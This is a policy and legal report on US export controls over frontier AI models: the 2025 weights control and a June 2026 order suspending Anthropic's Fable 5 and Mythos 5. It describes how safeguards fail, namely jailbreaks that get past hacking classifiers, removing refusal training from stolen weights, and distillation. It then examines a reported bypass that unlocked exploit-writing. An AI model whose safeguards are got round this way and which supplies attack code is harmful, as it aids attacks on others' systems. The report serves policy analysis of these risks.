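# Government power to keep foreign adversaries from frontier AI models when safeguards fail

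## What a government would be controlling, and how safeguards fail

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money, so only a few companies do it, mainly in the United States and China. The abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that helps programmers find flaws in their own software can also help a foreign intelligence service find flaws in the software a power company uses. Developers protect their models by securing the files, filtering what the models will answer, and checking who may open an account. If any of these safeguards fails, a government may want to intervene to keep the model from states it regards as hostile.

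The American government's main tool for keeping frontier AI models from foreign adversaries is export control, the law that governs what may leave the country or reach foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to order the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, counts that order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lawyers still dispute whether the law permits such an order, partly because "the model" can mean several different things.

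### Weights, access, answers and computing power

A model is stored as a file of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The weights and the architecture, the plan of how those numbers connect, make up the entire working model, so anyone who has both and enough computing power can run a private copy. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, created a control list entry for weights called ECCN 4E091. BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

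Most customers of the big American developers have hosted access, which means they send prompts over the internet to a model running on the provider's servers and get answers back. A control on weights would not affect these customers, because they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that it would affect the developer's own staff, since some of the people who work on the weights are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The developer may need those same people to repair a failed safeguard.

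A government could also try to control only dangerous answers, such as working code for breaking into a computer, which is dangerous whichever model wrote it. Everyone could still get the harmless answers, which are nearly all of them. But someone would have to separate the dangerous answers from the rest as the model produces them. Filters already do that, and this report concerns cases where the filter has failed.

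The remaining target is computing power. Training and running a model both take chips, so a government can hinder an adversary by restricting chips without controlling the model itself. Chips are easier to track than files because they are physical objects, but a customer can rent them from a data centre in a third country without taking delivery of any. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a BIS rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice.

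### Four ways to lose control of a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An adversary who finds one for a hosted model can keep getting answers for as long as it works, but every question has to pass through the provider's servers. The provider can patch the filter, close the account or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do so. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of the June order. A late order therefore still stops future answers, but it cannot retrieve those the adversary has already saved. How much those matter depends on the jailbreak, which may only get the model to find a few known software flaws or may open up everything it can do.

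Theft of the weights is much worse, since the thief holds the model itself. The provider's filters and account checks run on its own servers, so they do not protect a stolen copy. Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and that training is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Ordering the developer to cut off access does nothing to stop the thief, who no longer needs access. The thief still needs enough chips to run the copy, and withholding them is about the only option left.

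In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a hosted model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't need to jailbreak the hosted model, because training on ordinary, permitted answers transfers much of the ability it wants. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek in China have extracted capabilities from its models in this way. The adversary ends up holding the weights of a model that matches part of what the original can do. Cutting off access partway through makes the copy less capable than it would have been, but an order to the provider comes too late once the laboratory has finished collecting answers.

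Publication differs from the other three because the developer itself puts the weights online for anyone to download, so nobody has to defeat a safeguard. An adversary can then lawfully obtain the same weights it would otherwise have to steal. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. A government can try to stop the next release if the developer is within its reach, but it cannot recall the copies already made, which may be on private machines in many countries.

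A jailbreak is therefore the only safeguard failure in which the provider still controls the model the adversary is using. This matters for the choice of legal tool because export control attaches conditions to a transfer before it happens and is not a way to recover what has already been transferred.

### How American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act directs the President to control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers Americans' own activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence services, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS implements the act through detailed rules called the Export Administration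 Regulations (EAR).

An item is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) when the US Bureau of Industry and Security has jurisdiction over it. An item is a commodity, software or technology, so a service as such does not count. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover nearly all items located in the United States and nearly all items of American origin, wherever they are now. They also cover foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content (more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, more than 10 per cent for the most restricted ones) or are the direct product of particular American technology. Published software and technology are excluded, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files ready to make a gun. An item can be subject to the EAR without the exporter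 needing a licence.

To find out whether an item needs a licence, an exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Each listed item has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the Commerce Country Chart from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shows which reasons apply to which countries. If one of the item's reasons applies to the destination, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception is available. BIS also requires licences based on what the buyer will do with an item (the end use) or who the buyer is (the end user), and these requirements can cover EAR99 items too. Now that BIS has removed ECCN 4E091, the list has no entry written for model weights, so end use and end user are the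 likelier grounds for acting against a model at short notice.

Unlike a ban, a licence requirement allows a shipment to go ahead if the government approves it. Suppose an American supplier wants to ship advanced chips to a data centre in a third country that will rent computing power to a company headquartered in China. Under the rule BIS released in November 2026, the supplier needs a licence if the company will get access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The supplier's application describes the chips, the customer, the customer's owners and the intended use. BIS often consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, as the National Law Review explains, and it has committed to judging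 these applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Some of these shipments may well be approved.

In practice, a license requirement can differ very little from a ban. BIS announced a presumption of denial for exports of model weights under ECCN 4E091 to most destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. A company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. The right to apply also doesn't help a company that has to stop serving its customers while it waits for an answer.

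BIS's definition of an export covers passing on knowledge as well as sending something out of the country. Technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer in California reads controlled source code, BIS treats this as an export to France, and her employer needs a licence only if sending the same code to France would require one. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot readily read.

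Two further provisions show that the BIS test is broadly whether a foreigner can get at the technology in readable form. Someone who hands over a password, knowing that this will release controlled technology, needs the same authorisation as someone who hands over the technology itself. A company that keeps unclassified technology on a foreign server under strong end-to-end encryption has not exported it, provided that it did not deliberately choose a server in an arms-embargoed country. A user of a hosted model sees its answers but never its weights or code, and the open legal question behind the June 2026 order is whether showing someone those answers can amount to a release.

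Changing the control list normally means publishing a rule, which takes time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for specified transactions, starting immediately. One of the provisions that the Commerce Department cited in June 2026 lets BIS give such a notice for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain named countries. The regulation lets BIS notify a company individually or publish the notice for everyone.

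BIS had already sent is-informed letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before its October rule restricting chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer it cites saw the letters as a way for BIS to get ahead of its own efforts to regulate emerging technologies. He objected that they covered items not on the control list and treated companies unequally. His objection is fair, since a letter to one company does not bind a competitor with a similar product, and the competitor may not know that the letter exists. BIS also sends milder notices, including the "red flag" and "supplier list" letters listed in Crowell &amp; Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). These warn a company about particular foreign customers so that it checks more carefully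 before shipping.

### Adversaries, embargoed countries and foreigners

Politicians who want to keep AI from "foreign adversaries" are using a term that covers few states in American law. The Commerce Department's list, in the eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The department wrote the list for a separate set of rules on communications technology, and it applies only to them. The Justice Department keeps a similar list of "countries of concern" for its rules on sensitive personal data, but that list, in the eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern*, names Venezuela rather than Maduro.

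Export controllers more often use Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes the membership from the State Department, whose own list prevails if the two differ, according to the bureau's *Country Groups*. Because the list was made for arms sales, it is an odd guide to who might exploit an AI model, and it includes Libya as well as China. Macau is not in the group, so BIS has to name it separately in any rule meant to cover it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November 2026 chip rule covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country, which includes a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore.

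"Foreign person" is a much broader category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it to everyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, and to every company, government or other body not organised under American law. That covers more than nine-tenths of humanity, including a Canadian programmer on a work visa in San Francisco and the British Ministry of Defence, but not a Russian citizen with a green card. BIS did not design the category to test for hostility, and it is close to useless for that purpose. Licensing ordinarily depends on the country involved. A release to a Canadian counts as an export to Canada, which for many items requires no licence.

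The definition starts to have practical consequences when BIS requires a licence for all foreign persons, whatever their country. The June 2026 letter did this, although the military-intelligence provision behind it concerns only about ten countries. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Using the D:5 list instead would not affect most of the world's users, but the provider would have to find out where its customers are based and who owns the companies among them.

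American laws differ on who counts as a foreigner. The Justice Department's data rules treat anyone physically in the United States as a "U.S. person". CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person* reproduces the official example of a citizen of a country of concern who qualifies simply by being there. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), that same citizen is a foreign person if he has no green card or refugee status, so showing him controlled source code at the AI company where he works is an export to his country of citizenship.

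## The 2025 export control on model weights

The American government has published only one rule that listed model weights as a controlled item. A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, which would have needed a licence for export to any country. It also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are not public). The rule took effect at once, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice nobody had to comply.

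4E091 is still the most detailed American attempt to decide which models are dangerous enough to control and which foreigners may have a copy. Anyone who drafts a new control on weights will have to decide the same two things.

### Why BIS listed weights

BIS took its account of the danger largely from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had assessed in February 2024 that AI models could support powerful cyber attacks, military and intelligence work, and mass surveillance. They could also make it easier for people without specialist training to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model that was trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences and can give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice.

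The bureau also expected the same models to bring large benefits, in health care and education for instance, provided that vetted organisations held them securely. It therefore tried to let the weights spread outside the United States to holders it trusted, and much of the rule's complexity comes from defining those holders.

### The compute threshold

4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS had decided that the amount of computing used in training was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The count included both pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, and later training, according to National Law Review. A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 10^25 in later training would therefore have exceeded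 the threshold.

Developers rarely count operations one by one. The usual estimate is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the active parameters are the weights the model uses on each token. The 6 is there because running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and then working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

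Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on the same data takes an estimated 6 × 10^24, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Its developer would have to train it on more than 330 trillion tokens before 4E091 applied.

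The smaller model is probably less capable, but the calculation doesn't show that it is safe. Some models store a trillion weights but use only 50 billion of them on any one token. These models get the lower figure, although a thief who copied one would have all trillion weights. The estimate also ignores distillation. If the 20 trillion tokens were a stronger model's answers, the figure would still be 6 × 10^24. A specialised model that knows chemistry or biology, which is BIS's own example, could also be dangerous at a small fraction of the threshold.

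There are still decent practical reasons to use training compute as the threshold. A developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities require a trained model and can miss things. Among general-purpose models built at about the same time and in similar ways, more training compute usually means more ability. BIS needed a threshold that companies could apply without asking the agency whether a model was covered, and 10^26 operations provided one.

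The compute threshold would make a poor trigger for emergency action, however, because a model's training compute doesn't change when someone finds a serious jailbreak. BIS could use the threshold to decide which models to watch, but not to determine when a model's safeguards had failed.

### Published weights and weaker closed models

4E091 did not cover published weights, because published technology is outside the EAR. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it also did not cover models that someone else had built on published ones, up to a limit. The new model came under control only if the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If that open-weight model had taken 4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter would be only 10^25, so the limit would be 2.5 × 10^25. If it had taken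 2 × 10^26, the limit would be 5 × 10^25.

BIS also excluded closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. According to the summary in its licensing policy (BIS, 2025), 4E091 did not control a model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. Matching meant equal capability on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. If matching the most advanced published model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the closed model from the example above, trained with 1.2 × 10^26, would no longer have been controlled.

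Nothing in that wording limited the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have freed an American competitor's weights from the control by publishing a better model of its own. That makes sense, as there is little point in denying an adversary something weaker than what it already has. But the comparison depended on an estimate of how many operations a developer would need, and engineers could reasonably disagree about that estimate. BIS allowed developers to classify their own models or ask the bureau to confirm that a model was exempt. The benchmarks were also a weakness, because a closed model could trail the best published one on average and still be better at the one thing BIS feared. The exclusion could only raise the threshold, so if developers learned to get dangerous abilities from less computing, BIS would have had to write a new rule to lower it.

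Because publication was exempt, a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in Poland could lawfully post them online for everyone, including people in China. BIS wrote in its security guidelines for data centres that they did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Its reasons for exempting publication involve free speech and the limits of export law.

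### Who could hold a copy

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including the closest allies, but made an exception for companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive weights without a licence if they kept them in a data centre that met BIS's security conditions and was outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would presume denial of applications to send weights to companies based anywhere else.

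The exception depended more on where a company had its headquarters than on where the data centre was. An American company could have stored controlled weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to store them there and would probably not have got one. A subsidiary counted as belonging to the country of its ultimate parent, so the Brazilian company could not have avoided the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in London.

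BIS also lifted the deemed-export licence requirement for permanent regular employees of any nationality at companies based in the listed countries. An American developer could therefore have kept a Chinese engineer working on its most advanced model without applying for a licence.

The control did not restrict hosted access. In its conditions for data-centre operators approved in advance, BIS stated that it did not prohibit offering access to AI models through an API, the connection by which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers. BIS added that it would prohibit such access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. A Brazilian bank could have kept using an American model as long as it never held the weights. 4E091 was therefore not a precedent for the June 2026 order, and even full enforcement would not have stopped an adversary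 with an account and a working jailbreak.

### Security for copies abroad

The rule dealt with theft most directly through its conditions on data centres. Operators had to meet the American government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also needed a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse the weights.

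The operator also had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through every connection that reached them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed API. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, extraction in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second. A service with thousands of simultaneous users sends out far more than that, so most commercial services would have needed the narrow API.

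These are sensible precautions, but BIS imposed them as conditions of export, so they protected the copy abroad but not the original in the developer's American data centre. A spy would therefore have had reason to target the original instead. BIS also gave operators until January 2026 to meet the conditions, eight months after the rest of the rule was due to apply. It had stopped enforcing the rule long before then.

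### Models trained abroad on American chips

A foreign company might train its own model instead of importing American weights. BIS claimed authority over some of those models too, through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export control to goods that foreigners make with American technology. The bureau treated a data centre as a kind of factory and weights as its product. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists chips and servers among the "major components" of such a factory. If they were subject to American export control, so were any weights above the threshold that the data centre produced.

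An Indian company that trained a closed model of that size in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The company would still have needed a licence if it had fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular purpose) or quantised it (stored each weight less precisely to shrink the file).

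If a cloud provider rented computing power to a company based outside the listed countries to train a controlled model, BIS expected the provider to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A provider that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

The claim also extended to adversaries. A Chinese laboratory that trained a large closed model on American chips would have needed a licence from BIS to pass the weights to another company in China. BIS would have had no obvious way to learn of such a transfer, since the file would never have left China. Penalties are a real threat to a company with customers and assets in the United States, but the laboratories that most worried BIS had the least to lose by ignoring them.

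### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American partners protested against the rule. The rule's text shows likely grounds for their objections. The list of trusted countries included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. It left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, as well as India, Israel and Singapore. Most countries off the list faced a chip cap of 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the TechCrunch conversion given earlier. BIS would refuse further applications once a country reached its cap.

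Commerce sided with the industry when it dropped the rule. The department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and argued that the rule would have severely harmed industry and American interests. It wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI and dominate the world market. A foreign government that can't buy enough American chips, or hold an American model in its own data centres, has a reason to look for another supplier.

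BIS had tried to address some of these concerns in advance. It delayed compliance by four months so that companies could prepare and comment. The Federal Register record of BIS (2025) lists 67 comments. A country could also double its chip allowance if its government gave the US government suitable assurances.

The rule's defenders had the stronger argument on weights, at least commercially. American developers mostly sell hosted access, which the rule left alone, and they could have kept storing weights in their own secure data centres across most of the world. The partners' complaint is harder to answer, because a country whose companies may use a model but not hold its weights depends on an American provider that the US government can order to cut off access, as happened to foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

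### Eighteen months between non-enforcement and repeal

On 13 May 2025, Commerce issued a press release headed "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission", but it still had to publish a new rule to remove the old one, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The announcement led many accounts to date the end of the rule to May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* makes this error in its title, although its text correctly reports that the head of BIS had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

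At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, clarified the legal status of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), records that Commerce admitted it had only begun to rescind the rule and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

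GAO then found that Commerce should have submitted its decision not to enforce the regulation under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send every new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO concluded that the decision was a new rule because the department had told its staff to disregard an entire regulation rather than set priorities among cases.

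The government had promised not to enforce a regulation that was still on the books, but it had skipped a required step in making that promise. Pillsbury says this left companies to make compliance decisions based on their own appetite for risk. The confusion extended to an older licence requirement covering chips for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, which the AI Diffusion Rule had moved from one section of the regulations to another. Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS received questions about whether that requirement still applied and had to explain that it did.

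BIS was slow to repeal the control. It had said that it meant to rescind "portions" of the framework, and in February 2026 it sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). 4E091 was still on the control list when Commerce acted against Anthropic that June. BIS finally removed it on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule mainly about rented computing power. The removal was easy to miss because the press release from BIS (2026) mentioned neither model weights nor the AI Diffusion Rule.

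The November rule repealed all the controls on model weights, but Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide claim over certain foreign-made advanced chips. Until November 2026, BIS could have started enforcing the existing entry on weights, but now it would have to write a new one. Legal 500 regard the repeal as largely a formality because BIS had never enforced the controls, which is true of day-to-day compliance.

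### What is left

No listed control on weights remains. Unpublished weights of American origin are now most likely EAR99 items, which BIS can still control by end use or end user.

Some controls on chips and services also affect weights indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned Americans in a policy statement that they may need authorisation before giving support that could help train AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from January, allowed case-by-case approval of exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. If the buyer plans to rent out the computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will, without BIS's agreement, pass on weights trained on those chips to anyone not named on the licence.

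That condition resembles the abandoned claim over foreign-made weights, but it rests on a licence the exporter requested, and BIS can refuse the next shipment if someone violates the condition. It does not cover a model that an American developer has already trained in the United States.

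## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Neither the chip rules nor the unenforced control on weights gave the Commerce Department a way to withdraw a model that people were already using over the internet, but on Friday 12 June 2026 the department did so with a letter to Anthropic. The company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide that evening, three days after releasing them. The public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

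### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the best human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme whose members use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic fitted Fable 5, which was for general use, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. It set them strictly enough that they also block many harmless requests. A user who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

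Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expected that somebody eventually would. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

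Researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found the jailbreak that led to the order. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects conflicting accounts of how the government learned of it. The *Financial Times* heard that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials on 12 June about frontier models in general. A White House official told *WIRED* that Jassy called the Treasury Secretary about Fable 5 specifically. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

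That afternoon the White House called Anthropic, described the models as a national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to disable them, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, Washington time. When Lutnick spoke with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that evening, Amodei said the company could no longer keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that thezvi quotes.

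Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. LBC reports that it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### What the letter required

Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models". The letter did not formally order a shutdown. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the key sentence, which covers "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person" wherever located. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text the next day.

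According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had to apply for each licence through BIS's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter to change or end it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

An American in Ohio could therefore have lawfully kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell who she was. Anthropic's engineers on work visas and the AI Security Institute in London, which had just helped test Fable 5's safeguards, could not have used either model without a licence.

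Lutnick's letter named the models, whereas the 2025 control had covered only their weights. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, believe this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A control on weights would not have affected customers, but the letter did, on the theory that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. One customer sued over that theory on 23 June.

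Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second was the EAR provision on military-intelligence use. Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick asserted the risk that the second provision requires but did not say why he believed it existed. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out.

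Members of Congress were still demanding reasons the following week, according to a report that Rep. Liccardo's office reproduced. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He may well be right that the law didn't require one. But BIS often consults three other departments before it licenses a chip shipment, and it had less formal review for this letter, which took a product away from users worldwide.

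### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers and former White House AI czar, published the administration's version of events on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post, which said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Sacks argued that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass that lets people operate such a weapon "not serious". Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

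Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government.

In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed something its first statement had left out: in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap ones, could write the same exploit demonstration, so a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed Fable 5 for any of this.

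There is little independent evidence. The best comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who helped the Defense Department set up its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. Anthropic gave her the report to assess, and she says the company is not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduces. She found that Amazon's researchers had used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, Fable 5 had done routine defensive work and behaved as its makers intended.

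Other people who knew of Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Defenders write them to check that a repair has worked, and attackers can use them as a starting point. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

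Stamos was also campaigning against the order. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed his open letter by 14 June, and nearly 150 by 16 June. Their opinion on what defenders lose when a model becomes unavailable deserves respect, but it is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

Anthropic says that technical evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had before the order and the revised ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as failed. But this is the company's paraphrase, published on the day the controls were lifted.

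Anthropic therefore has the better case about what the demonstration showed. The government's stronger argument is that a bypass that turns up trivial flaws in a test could turn up serious ones when someone else aims it at real software, and that officials could not wait to find out. thezvi, who regards the government's claims as nonsense, proposes a fair way to check. It would use a flaw in real, unpatched software that Mythos 5 can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot, and test whether someone who doesn't know where to look can exploit it with Fable 5 and the bypass.

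Anthropic's published comparison does not resolve that question because it used the flaws in Amazon's report. If even a weak model can find a flaw, finding it does not show whether a user has reached a strong model's abilities.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government then acted "reluctantly". Speaking to Fox Business, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Another official claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. By this account, the first call included no technical details, only the request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

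Both accounts can be mostly true. Fable 5 was still running when the letter came, so Anthropic had not withdrawn it within the 90 minutes. Anthropic also could not have repaired the bypass in that time, because the eventual repair required training a new classifier. So Amodei had to decide that afternoon whether to take down a very widely used model because of a spoken warning. Anthropic wanted evidence first, but the officials wanted the model offline while the two sides talked.

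Even thezvi thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down and argued afterwards. This seems tactically right. A voluntary pause might have been short, and it might have spared Mythos 5 and the foreign staff. But it would also have taught the government that it can get a model taken down with a phone call.

President Trump added to the confusion on 19 June by telling an interviewer that he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He may have meant its conduct after the letter, in which case his remark would not contradict his officials' complaint about the hours before it.

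### The China question

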